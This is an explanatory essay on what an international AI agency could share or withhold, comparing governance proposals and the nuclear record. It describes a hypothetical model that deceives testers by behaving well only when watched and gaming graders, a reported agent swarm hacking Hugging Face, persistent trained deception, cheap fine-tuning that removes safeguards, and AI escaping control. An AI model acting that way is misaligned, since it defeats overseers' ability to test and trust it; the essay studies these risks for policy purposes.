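# Secrecy and openness in international AI institutions: can safety knowledge be shared while capability knowledge is restricted?

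## What do secrecy and openness mean for an international AI agency?

An international AI agency would be a body that states set up to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence across borders. It might write safety standards, test models, collect accident reports and, in stronger versions, inspect laboratories and data centres. This work would give it technical information. Some of that information would help governments build more powerful AI, some would help them avoid a disaster, and much of it would do both. The agency would therefore need rules on what to release, to whom and in what form.

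Suppose that a laboratory in one member state finds out why its newest model deceives its testers. The model behaves well whenever it can tell it is being tested, but cuts corners when customers use it. The researchers trace the fault to training, which rewarded answers that looked right to the graders, so the model learned to make its answers look right. They document the cause, a test that catches the behaviour, what the model did before anyone noticed, and a change to the training process that largely fixes the problem. The change also makes the model better at long tasks, because it no longer fakes the hard steps. Should the agency share the finding with a rival state that is training a similar model, quite possibly with the same fault?

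No existing body could take that decision. The usual comparison is with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors national nuclear programmes to check that they stay peaceful. AI has no counterpart with powers of inspection, and the politics of late 2026 do not favour one. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while President Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, gave a more technical reason for doubt, which is that the spread of the technology is too hard to control.

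The United States and China, though rivals, have a limited arrangement. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had made clear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. By November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two governments are therefore already close to the choice in the example, but they have no agency to make it for them.

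### Two dangers and two information policies

Misuse means people or states deliberately use AI to do harm, as when a criminal group uses a model to write code for an attack on a hospital's computers. Loss of control means AI systems act against the intentions of those responsible for them, in ways people cannot correct. A plausible early step towards loss of control is that a model hides its behaviour from testers.

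An agency that worries mainly about misuse has to treat each recipient of information as a possible misuser. If a rival state would use a better model against its neighbours, anything that improves that state's models adds to the danger. The cautious policy is to release little information and vet whoever receives it.

The reasoning reverses when the worry is loss of control. The rival's government wants to run a model that deceives its own testers no more than anyone else does, and an accident there may also harm other states. An agency with this worry should want the finding to reach every laboratory that could make the same mistake. It should want the rival's laboratories to have it before most others, since they are building systems powerful enough for the mistake to matter.

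The United States acted on both lines of thought towards China within a fortnight. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of another. China called the accusation groundless. On 20 September Bessent said that the United States had proposed a system for notifying China of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, argued that such a system requires the two sides only to acknowledge that they share certain vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first.

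Neither danger alone determines how secretive an agency should be, however. Guest and Williams (2024) point out in *Topics for track IIs* that spreading the means to build powerful systems may also make accidents more likely. Their brief covers what American and Chinese experts can discuss in unofficial talks without leaking sensitive information. With more developers, there is a higher chance that one is careless, and a narrower gap between competitors may tempt each to skimp on safety. An agency that feared only loss of control would therefore still have reason to keep some of its knowledge secret. It would also have to consider risk compensation, the tendency to take more risk because a safety measure makes an activity seem safer.

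An agency that feared only misuse would benefit if a rival's developers learned to stop criminals from exploiting their models. But it would be hard to agree on what counts as misuse. Guest and Williams give the example of China's requirement that generative AI uphold core socialist values. A technique for blocking harmful requests could also block political ones, so the agency would have to ask what the recipient meant to filter out.

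### Capability knowledge and safety knowledge

If secrecy and openness conflict, an obvious compromise is to restrict capability knowledge and share safety knowledge. Capability knowledge is information that helps someone build or run a more powerful AI system. It includes training methods, architectures (the internal designs of models) and elicitation techniques, which use prompts, tools or extra training to bring out the most a model can do. One example would be a method for training a model to stay on task through a week of programming.

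Safety knowledge is information that helps prevent harm from AI systems. It comes in three main forms:

- Alignment techniques are methods of getting a system to do what its developers intend. The laboratory's change to its training process is one.
- Evaluation methods are ways of finding out what a system can do or is inclined to do, such as a test of whether a model will try to copy itself onto a server outside its developer's control.
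- Incident data are records of what went wrong. In July 2026, Lim and Kok report, an autonomous swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Incident data on that case would cover how the agents got in, what they were trying to do and how people noticed.

These definitions sort information by its use, but the same information can have two uses. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is then trained to give the kind they prefer. Guest and Williams observe that this makes a system easier to steer, which lowers the risk of accidents but also makes the system more useful to whoever runs it, including for offensive purposes. A capability externality is a gain in a system's power that comes as a side effect of safety work. Some externalities go beyond steering. For example, interpretability research,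 which studies what happens inside a model, seems to have contributed to methods that let models handle longer texts.

Safety and capability knowledge also overlap in evaluation. To learn whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, evaluators may deliberately push it to help as well as it can, and their notes on how they did so are capability knowledge. In incident reports, a full account of a break-in can also help someone carry out another. How much of each kind of safety knowledge is left once someone has removed the dangerous part is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between the three kinds.

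### What an agency can withhold, and from whom

Secrecy can mean at least three practices. A developer can withhold its methods, so that others do not learn how to build a similar system. It can keep its systems' capability levels secret. It can also withhold model weights, the numbers inside a trained model that encode what it has learned. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model without knowing how its makers trained it.

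A developer can disclose a model's test scores, weights or training methods without disclosing the others. A company may publish the scores but keep the weights and training recipe secret. Makers of open-weight models release the weights but often say little about the training. Withholding weights does not fully protect the capabilities they contain. If the American accusations of distillation are right, the accused firms trained their own models on other models' answers, without access to the weights.

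Guest and Williams draw the distinction that matters most for an agency, between proliferation and capability disclosure. They use "proliferation" for the spread of information about how to build AI systems with greater offensive or dual-use (both civilian and military) capabilities. In a wider sense, proliferation is the spread of the means to build or use dangerous AI systems to more actors, including through stolen or released weights. Capability disclosure reveals how far a country or developer has progressed, but the recipient may learn nothing about how to make the same progress.

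Proliferation does harm by strengthening the recipient, whereas disclosure may help the recipient to plan. A rival that learns of a country's superior AI cyber defence can invest in other kinds of attack, and one that learns of a weakness in the AI systems running critical infrastructure knows where to strike. A rival that knows what it faces may also act more boldly. Guest and Williams worry only about unintended disclosure, because states sometimes reveal their strength on purpose, and in several historical cases this was stabilising. They are unsure whether disclosure makes states race harder to build AI.

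Disclosure is also the harder of the two to prevent in conversations about safety. Guest and Williams describe how it can happen without anyone naming a capability. If a developer mentions that it has begun testing for a particular danger, listeners may infer, rightly or wrongly, that its models are close to posing it. Some governments would count this as a benefit. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials believe safety talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. The talks presumably give Beijing similar insight into Washington's, which is one reason either side might send delegates with little to say.

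Openness also takes different forms. Publication makes information available to everyone, including people nobody has vetted, and cannot be undone. An agency can instead share information with selected recipients and attach conditions, though it then depends on their discretion. Several arrangements fall between these two. An agency might publish a sanitised report, without details that would help an attacker or competitor, and give the full version to a few governments. Under tiered access, different recipients get different levels of detail under different conditions.

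The risks and benefits of sharing safety knowledge depend partly on what is already public. Guest and Williams cite published research showing that language models trained to deceive stayed deceptive after developers applied existing safety techniques. Rivals can discuss that result at little extra risk, since both can read it. A description of a similar problem in an unreleased model would be more useful, but a laboratory will find it hard to give one without revealing something about the model.

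### Four ways in which cooperation with a rival can do harm

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives a more systematic account of the risks. It defines cooperation broadly, to include states that pursue a common goal in parallel, states that work on it jointly, and a leading state that hands over a technique out of self-interest. It then describes four ways in which cooperating on AI safety could go wrong for a state.

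Joint safety research could produce more powerful AI systems than anyone had before, if safety and capability improve together or if developers can turn a safety result into a better product. A state that wanted such gains for itself would object. Bucknall and colleagues add that this can be a reason not to do some research at all, even at home.

Cooperation could help the rival catch up. This concern is about the gap between the two sides, whether or not the frontier moves. A leader that explains a two-year-old technique to a laggard loses part of its lead, even though the frontier may not move. A joint discovery that benefits both equally advances the frontier but leaves the gap unchanged. The rival may gain from the results or from knowledge and resources it obtains along the way, including tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working together and documents do not convey. This concern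 already shapes American policy well beyond research. Sedensky (2026) reported in *Bessent* that Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development on the ground that slowing down would help China catch up.

It could expose other sensitive information, by which Bucknall and colleagues mean secrets outside AI. Their example is a study of how badly AI-driven cyberattacks could damage a country's digital infrastructure, which may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. Their scheme has no separate category for capability disclosure. It fits best here because its harm also comes from what the rival learns about the state, not from any improvement in the rival's models.

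Finally, cooperation could enable sabotage. A partner with access to a shared system might insert a backdoor, a hidden flaw to exploit later, or misuse the joint project's computers and other resources. Openness sometimes protects against this better than secrecy does. Bucknall and colleagues suggest openly developing the tools that check whether states are keeping an agreement, and paying outsiders to look for flaws, so that a planted one is more likely to be found.

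The list comes from reasoning, informed by game theory, about what states might fear. The paper does not claim that the list is complete, and the list does not show how often such harms have happened. The paper also does not weigh the specific benefits of cooperation in each area, so a risk under any of the four headings still has to be weighed against the accident that sharing might prevent. The size of the risk also varies with the subject. The paper judges that rivals can cooperate more easily on agreed protocols and verification research than on shared infrastructure or evaluations.

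The four risks can differ widely between parts of the laboratory's finding. The explanation alone, that the graders rewarded answers for looking right, would add little to anyone's power and give no access to anything, although it would reveal that the laboratory has a model that can tell a test from ordinary work. The test for the fault would be riskier if it came with prompts that draw unusually strong performance out of a model. The record of the incident might identify customers and weak points in their systems. The change to the training process would raise the most serious objection, because it would make the rival's model better at long pieces of work as well as more honest. But it would also do the most to prevent the rival's accident.

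## What would each kind of agency keep secret or share?

Several published proposals for governing advanced AI include rules on information, and they differ widely in how they would treat the laboratory's finding. Their rules often don't follow the simple pattern of secrecy to prevent misuse and openness to prevent loss of control.

### Keeping dangerous models from terrorists

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want governments to guard AI somewhat as they guard the ingredients of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Their strategy also covers rival states and loss of control, but the part on nonproliferation is mainly about terrorists and other rogue actors. That part aims to protect model weights and research ideas. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall weights once they are published. The strategy therefore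 proposes an international agreement not to release the weights of models above certain capability thresholds, such as matching an expert virologist.

The plan aims to protect these secrets from well-funded terrorists and from employees who might leak weights on principle. It does not try to protect them from a superpower such as China, a goal Hendrycks and colleagues consider implausible. That could take years, and because Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers at most US AI companies, the companies would have to drive out people they depend on. Hendrycks and colleagues worry less about theft by a rival superpower than about a public release, which would reach everyone.

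Even this limited secrecy requires a good deal of sharing. Security agencies know how foreign hackers work but seldom tell private firms, so under the plan governments would pass on threat intelligence. AI companies would tell each other and the government about security incidents, suspicious staff and best practices. Virologists with a legitimate need could use dangerous capabilities after an identity check. Between rival states, the strategy favours inspections to check whether a data centre is being used to build a destabilising model. It suggests that AI systems might one day carry out these inspections, because they could report a verdict without revealing anything else.

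Hendrycks and colleagues also propose a general rule that dual-use technology should spread widely if it favours defenders, but not if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They include AI for biology among the technologies that should not spread widely, since an engineered virus would spread faster than anyone could develop a cure. Under this rule, the laboratory's test for deception could go to almost anyone, because it would give an attacker little help. The rule is harder to apply to the change in training, which is dual-use.

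*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes shifting much of the restriction from knowledge to hardware. An International AI Agency would set safety and security standards and monitor whether states apply them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to states that do not comply. Chips are easier to withhold than ideas because few companies can make them and a country that stops receiving new ones soon falls behind.

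The rest of Belfield's scheme is about collecting information. Developers would notify their governments before the largest training runs, describe their security, report big data centres and hand over safety test results. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, would pool what they learn, such as the date a company plans to start training, collections of dangerous answers that models have given, and data from interpretability research. Partner governments would see test results in confidence, and the public would probably get a version without the sensitive details.

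Belfield also wants to limit what monitors learn. To look for secret training runs, an auditor could send cryptographic challenges to random chips. A late answer would suggest that a chip was busy, but wouldn't reveal what it was computing. Inspectors might examine only a random selection of chips to check that nobody had tampered with the monitoring equipment.

Membership is the weak point for preventing accidents. Belfield recognizes that including China would make states less likely to undercut each other on safety, but thinks an agency of US allies is more likely because of antagonism, Chinese objections to chip export controls and fear of espionage. China would still attend broader summits where governments share evidence about risks. The laboratory's finding might therefore reach London and Tokyo within days, while a Chinese laboratory with the same fault waited for the public summary.

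### Can withholding models make things worse?

Plans of this kind divide the world into members and outsiders. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, notes the criticism that a club of technologically advanced states may deepen global inequality. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that exclusion can also undermine safety.

Most countries cannot train a leading model. According to a 2024 count cited by Gomes, only 39 countries hosted public cloud facilities, and only 30 of those offered the processors AI needs. With open-weight models, countries that cannot train a leading model can still run AI on their own machines and adapt it to their needs. If the supply of these models stops and nothing replaces it, people use forbidden tools in secret, depend on foreign cloud companies or turn to suppliers outside Western regulation. Auditors,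 who could see some of this activity before, then see very little of it.

As evidence, Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the consultancy Gartner, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Both examples show people getting round a ban, but neither concerns withheld weights or shows how much use there would have been without the ban. They are much stronger evidence that restriction drives some activity out of sight than that it makes the world less safe overall.

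Gomes's second argument is about fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, and many companies that keep their weights secret sell it as a service, so keeping the weights secret does not remove the danger. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's service to break the safeguards of one of its models with ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

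A company that discovers such an attack can still change its service or cut off the customer. But as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) stress in *Beyond the Binary*, nobody can recall released weights, and users can copy and alter them indefinitely. Users who mean no harm may also weaken the safeguards by accident while adapting a model, and standard tests often miss the damage. Özcan and colleagues therefore want the degree of openness to depend on demonstrated safety, with developers releasing a powerful model's weights only when there is credible evidence that they can control the risks.

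More recent experience gives some support to both sides. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, links powerful open-weight models to many cases of misuse and estimates that they are only 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. So if one developer holds back its weights, another may well release a comparable model within a year. Withholding weights would delay such releases for longer if all the leading developers agreed to it, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose for expert virologist models.

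Gomes does not want uncontrolled release either. The paper distinguishes restriction alone from restriction with a supervised alternative, such as subsidised access to monitored cloud computers, and predicts that the alternative would keep more activity visible. Gomes would prefer to let weights circulate widely and build checks into the chips that run them, but smaller models already run on consumer machines without such checks. The supervised alternative is more practical for an agency that wants to keep dangerous weights from spreading, and it requires the agency to offer something to the countries it excludes.

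### What competitors say they can share

The Singapore agenda starts from what rivals could gain by cooperating. Its steering committee includes Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab. People from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei contributed. The agenda is a scientific document that binds no government, but is useful evidence of what experts on both sides of the US-Chinese rivalry will support in public.

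*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) centres on an "area of mutual interest", which it defines as research products and information that developers would find it in their own interest to share widely. The 2026 edition defines it as research and information on which they can collaborate with minimal downside risk. This test is more cautious, since developers may have little reason to share something even if sharing it is harmless. Both editions give certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as examples. The 2026 edition compares these with the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share while competing for orders.

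The 2026 edition adds that companies and governments may benefit from sharing carefully defined risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which a developer must act. It also calls for shared reporting of serious incidents and shared filters that keep weapons-related material out of training data.

Misuse is as much a reason for this openness as loss of control, and a government that feared only misuse could accept nearly all of it. The filters would make it harder for terrorists to get help from a model, and incident reporting is partly meant to deal with AI-enabled cyberattacks. The contributors argue that no country benefits when malicious actors gain new abilities, because the harm would reach everyone.

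The agenda is less clear about where sharing should stop, because it exempts sensitive intellectual property without defining what counts as sensitive. The laboratory's improved training process would very likely qualify, so the exemption might cover the part of the finding that would do most to prevent a rival's accident. Evaluations are also less straightforward than the list of examples suggests. The agenda cites Bucknall and colleagues in support, although they considered evaluations one of the harder areas for rivals to cooperate on. It also calls for evaluation reports to include the elicitation procedure, which is capability knowledge.

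### A treaty against superintelligence that restricts research

The clearest exception to the simple pairing of dangers and policies is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research organisation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues mainly fear that AI far more capable than people will escape human control and cause human extinction, yet their treaty would ban publishing or teaching some kinds of AI research.

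The United States and China would lead a coalition with its own technical body. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. Anyone who owns more than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities.

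Limits on computing are not enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, or about a hundredfold in a little over four years. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to carry out 10²⁴ operations. After those four years of research, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about a week, possibly without inspectors knowing. Single discoveries can also bring sudden jumps, and by one estimate the transformer, the design behind most language models, cut the computing needed sevenfold.

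Belfield's plan has the same weakness. Belfield says that the case for it would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or developers found better ways to train a model across scattered machines. Scher and colleagues try to prevent both. Article VIII of their treaty restricts four kinds of research:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computing it needs
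- methods of training outside monitored facilities or of evading the limits on computing
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A division of the technical body would classify such work as either controlled or prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled research and make it available for review. Nobody could do prohibited research, and no state could help spread it by publishing, teaching, funding or hosting it. Under Article IX, each country would set up a secure system for people to report forbidden discoveries they made by accident and to keep those discoveries from spreading. The treaty provides for interviews with researchers and auditors inside high-risk organisations, but it is unclear whether such rules could be enforced.

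If a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, a careless developer is as dangerous as a malicious one. Better training methods add to the danger whoever has them, so the treaty keeps them from friends as well as enemies, which would be unnecessary if the only fear were terrorists.

### What the treaty leaves open to safety research

Article VIII neither forbids alignment research nor expressly exempts it. The general rule permits research that would not materially advance superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. Much safety work would be allowed, such as testing a model for deception, explaining why it misbehaved or recording what it did, because none of this improves a training method.

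Alignment techniques that alter training are more likely to be restricted. The laboratory's change makes models better at long tasks, so officials could classify it as restricted research. Even if they did not, training runs above 10²² operations may use only techniques on an approved list, so a new way of making models honest would need approval before anyone could try it in a run of that size.

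Other articles allow for safety work. Under Article IV the technical body can make exceptions for safety evaluations, including for training runs above the upper limit. Article XIII lets the body test models and give governments a summary of the results. Its director-general may release the details, even to the public, after judging that this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. This at least sets a test for when safety should override secrecy, but the test depends heavily on one official's judgement, and the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions.

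The lack of an exemption matters because the treaty exists partly to allow time for alignment research. Scher and colleagues suggest that the restrictions might end once the field has spent years successfully solving alignment problems, among other conditions. In their illustrative timetable, governments support safety research from the start and put much more effort into it once the ban is in force. Researchers would progress more slowly if they could not publish some of their results or try new methods on larger models. An explicit exemption would help them but would also give laboratories a reason to present capability research as alignment research.

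While the treaty restricts what researchers may tell the world, it would make the United States and China far more open with each other than they are now. Before a monitored training run, a state would have to report all the code and data. The technical body would have to pass everything it received to both governments. The treaty also requires the body to protect commercial and state secrets, and forbids inspectors from taking data off site. It is hard to see how the body could fully honour both duties. Scher and colleagues accept that verification may leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its technological lead.

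The earlier steps in their timetable are more modest. Each year the two countries would confidentially tell each other what their most consequential AI systems are for and what they can do, which hardware they use, and where their data centres are. They would not share weights or algorithms. In Guest and Williams's terms, this is capability disclosure without proliferation.

### Who is supposed to build advanced AI?

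The danger that worries an author is thus a poor guide to the rules that author will propose. A better guide is whether the plan is for several parties to build advanced AI or for everyone to stop. If several will build it, each depends on the others to do it safely, so there is a case for sharing safety knowledge even when it helps them build better systems. If nobody should build it, sharing that knowledge has little of that benefit but still risks helping someone build it. States then mainly need evidence that the others are keeping the agreement.

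| Proposal | What it withholds or bans | What it wants reported | What it shares, and with whom | Who builds advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Weights of models that could cause a catastrophe; sensitive research ideas | Security incidents | Threat intelligence and best practices, between companies and their government | Several states, but none may race to superintelligence |
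| Belfield | Advanced chips, from states that do not comply | Planned training runs, security, data centres, test results | Safety data and test results, between members' safety institutes | Mainly the United States and its allies |
| The 2026 Singapore Consensus | Sensitive intellectual property | Serious incidents | Risk thresholds, standards and some evaluations, even between competitors | Competing companies and countries |
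| Scher and colleagues | Research that advances superintelligence or undermines verification | Chips, training code and training data | All the technical body's information, with the United States and China; test summaries, with member states | Nobody, until it is safe |

The first three designs all leave room for several builders, but they differ on who should share with whom. Belfield would share most freely among American allies because, under the plan, those states would build frontier systems together. The Singapore contributors take competition between American and Chinese developers for granted, so they look for things that both can share. Hendrycks and colleagues fall between these two. They accept that rival superpowers will have powerful AI, but they expect states to sabotage any project that seems close to superintelligence. They therefore want rivals to be able to inspect each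 other's projects, but do not propose that rivals help each other to build.

What an agency would keep secret depends partly on the danger it is meant to prevent. A terrorist would want a finished model, so plans to prevent misuse focus on model weights and the chips needed to train and run them. A treaty against superintelligence also has to cover training methods, because a better method could let someone train a forbidden model on unmonitored hardware.

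An agency founded today would have to assume that advanced AI has several builders, since American and Chinese companies are both developing it. Its members might later decide to stop development, as in the timetable of Scher and colleagues. By then the agency might have given every major laboratory a training method that made models both safer and more capable, and it could not take the method back.

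## What does the nuclear record show about sharing safety and keeping weapons knowledge secret?

Governments faced a similar choice in 1945. The physics behind the atomic bomb was also expected to lead to electricity and new medical treatments, and the United States, then the only country that had built a bomb, had to decide what to share. Over the following decades, it first proposed handing the dangerous work to an international body, then kept almost everything secret, and later released a great deal of reactor science. In a few cases, it also helped rivals make their weapons safer.

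### Dividing safe activities from dangerous ones

In early 1946 the US government asked five consultants how to bring atomic energy under international control. The group, led by David Lilienthal, included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. Their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) is usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, because Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired the committee they advised. The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would have a monopoly on every dangerous part of atomic energy work. Countries and companies could do the rest.

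In their view, an activity was dangerous if it solved any of the three problems a bomb-maker faces: getting uranium, using it to produce enough plutonium or uranium-235 (the materials that can explode), and making a weapon from them. A plant also counted as dangerous if small alterations would let it solve one of these problems. The dangerous activities therefore included mining uranium, enriching it (raising the share of uranium-235), running reactors that produce plutonium, and researching atomic explosives.

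Activities counted as safe if, with minimal supervision, they could not physically contribute to a weapon, whatever the operator intended. The clearest case was the use of radioactive tracers in medicine and research. Small research reactors also qualified. Power stations were more marginal, but the consultants would have allowed some of them. This test is attractive because nobody has to judge whether a recipient is trustworthy.

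For the power stations, the test relied on denaturing, which means mixing the bomb material with something that spoils it for explosives but leaves it usable as fuel. The consultants estimated that a country that seized the fuel from one such reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons, so "safe" meant that others would have time to notice. Denaturing works for uranium because fuel with little uranium-235 cannot explode without further enrichment. But it failed for plutonium, as the United States showed in 1962 when it successfully tested a device made with reactor-grade plutonium, which contains much more of the isotope that was supposed to spoil it than weapons-grade plutonium does.

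The consultants had allowed for such surprises, warning that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed" and that an agency unable to re-examine it would not deserve confidence. An agency that draws such a line therefore needs its own experts who understand the dangerous work well enough to see when something considered safe has become dangerous.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report applies similar reasoning to knowledge and recommends releasing American secrets in stages. Other governments would first get the theory they needed to judge the plan, with almost no practical know-how. The Authority would receive everything about a field, including practical details, once it began work in that field, and it might not receive weapons research until late. The consultants admitted that a government acting in bad faith could use even the first stage to speed up a bomb programme, perhaps by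 a year or so and perhaps not at all. They accepted this risk because the talks could not succeed unless the other governments knew enough to see that nothing important was missing. They also thought that too much caution might prevent the Authority from ever being established.

The plan was never tested. The United States presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946, the Soviet Union made a counter-proposal, and the negotiations failed.

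### Secrecy from the moment of discovery

Meanwhile, Congress was writing its own law. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft, from December 1945, would have left basic nuclear science free and restricted only the related technical information. The two proved difficult to distinguish, according to Quist's history of the American secrecy rules, *Security Classification of Information*. News of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada strengthened the case for tight control, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted nearly all nuclear information, both scientific and technical.

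The Act created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the materials for them and using those materials to generate power. Such information is "born classified", which means that it is restricted as soon as someone produces it, without any official's decision. This applies even to private researchers who have never worked for the government. Officials can only remove information from the category. To do so under the 1946 Act, the Atomic Energy Commission had to determine that publication would not adversely affect the country's defence and security. One of its directors of classification found that hard to conclude, since almost any scientific result might help an adversary a little.

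The advantage of a born-secret rule is that it applies to a dangerous discovery immediately, before any official has heard of it. Scher and colleagues propose something similar for AI in a draft treaty that would oblige states to contain forbidden discoveries that researchers make by accident.

But the born-secret rule is hard to enforce against people who work from public sources. In 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, which the journalist Howard Morland had pieced together from unclassified documents and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on whether the rule is constitutional.

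The 1946 Act also barred the United States from exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy with any other country until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Even Britain, whose scientists had worked on the wartime bomb, lost most of its access. The secrecy may have delayed the Soviet and British bombs, but it did not prevent them. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, with help from its spies in the American project, and Britain tested one in 1952.

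Stronger evidence for secrecy comes from before the Act, when there was less to hide and the people who knew it agreed among themselves to keep it secret. In 1940 physicists in the United States withheld a measurement showing that graphite would make an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Quist thinks the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result. The episode shows that withholding one fact for a few years can matter a good deal, although in this case it mattered because the fact could have corrected a German mistake.

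Secrecy within the wartime project also caused problems, some of them for safety. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, insisted that people know only what their job required. Quist reports that this policy significantly delayed progress at least once. Workers at a uranium plant in Oak Ridge also came close to setting off an accidental chain reaction, allegedly because of the policy.

The scientists who advised Groves on what to release considered how long a secret was likely to last. In August 1945 the government published an official account of the project, and its author and a colleague drew up rules for what it could include. The rules, which Quist sets out in full, required that information be useful to readers and that competent scientists already know it or be able to guess it. The information also had to either have no real bearing on bomb production or be something that 15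 competent scientists could discover in a good college laboratory within a year. The last condition took account of what withholding the information would achieve, which the 1946 Act did not.

A committee under the physicist Richard Tolman then wrote the first general declassification policy. Its members doubted that concealing science could strengthen the United States in the long run. They saw good reasons for close control if war was likely within five or ten years, but expected such control to weaken the country disastrously after perhaps twenty. An AI agency could weigh the same trade-off over shorter periods. Because open-weight models follow the frontier so closely, a typical capability secret may lose much of its value within a year or so, while a safety result withheld for that year might have prevented an accident.

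### What came of releasing reactor science

By 1953 the policy of near-total secrecy had lost much of its purpose, since two other countries had the bomb. That December President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations an international agency to promote peaceful uses of the atom, which began the policy known as Atoms for Peace. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept the born-secret rule but let American companies build reactors and let the government share civil technology with countries that promised not to use it for weapons. At a United Nations conference in Geneva in 1955, scientists from both sides of the Cold War presented reactor research that their governments had kept secret. Some papers covered the chemistry of separating plutonium from used fuel. The agency Eisenhower had proposed, the IAEA, was founded in 1957 both to promote nuclear energy and to check that nobody diverted it to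 weapons.

India's programme is the best-known example of how sharing nuclear technology for peaceful purposes could go wrong. Canada supplied a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both for peaceful use. India used plutonium from that reactor in the nuclear explosive it tested in 1974. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and became much more careful about exporting equipment for enriching uranium and separating plutonium. This moved the line between what was shared and what was restricted back towards where the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had drawn it.

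In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 agreements on civil nuclear cooperation between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received civil nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to get a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. Fuhrmann argues that this help makes a weapons programme cheaper and more likely to succeed, which tempts leaders who might otherwise not have tried.

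The IAEA's technical cooperation programme provides training, equipment and advice to member states. Much of this is for medicine, farming or water management, but some concerns the nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of steps from mining uranium to handling used fuel. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014) found that countries that received assistance related to the fuel cycle were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. An agency whose purpose includes preventing proliferation may therefore have contributed to it.

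Such studies are hard to interpret because countries choose what to ask for. A government that already wants a bomb has more reason to request help with the fuel cycle, so the request may be a result of a weapons programme rather than a cause. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but cannot remove it when a government hides its intentions. Even so, the study supports distinguishing between kinds of help by subject. Training in how to process nuclear fuel teaches some of the skills needed to make a bomb, while a project to improve crops does little for a bomb programme. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) likewise found that sensitive assistance, such as plants for making bomb material, was the help most likely to spread weapons.

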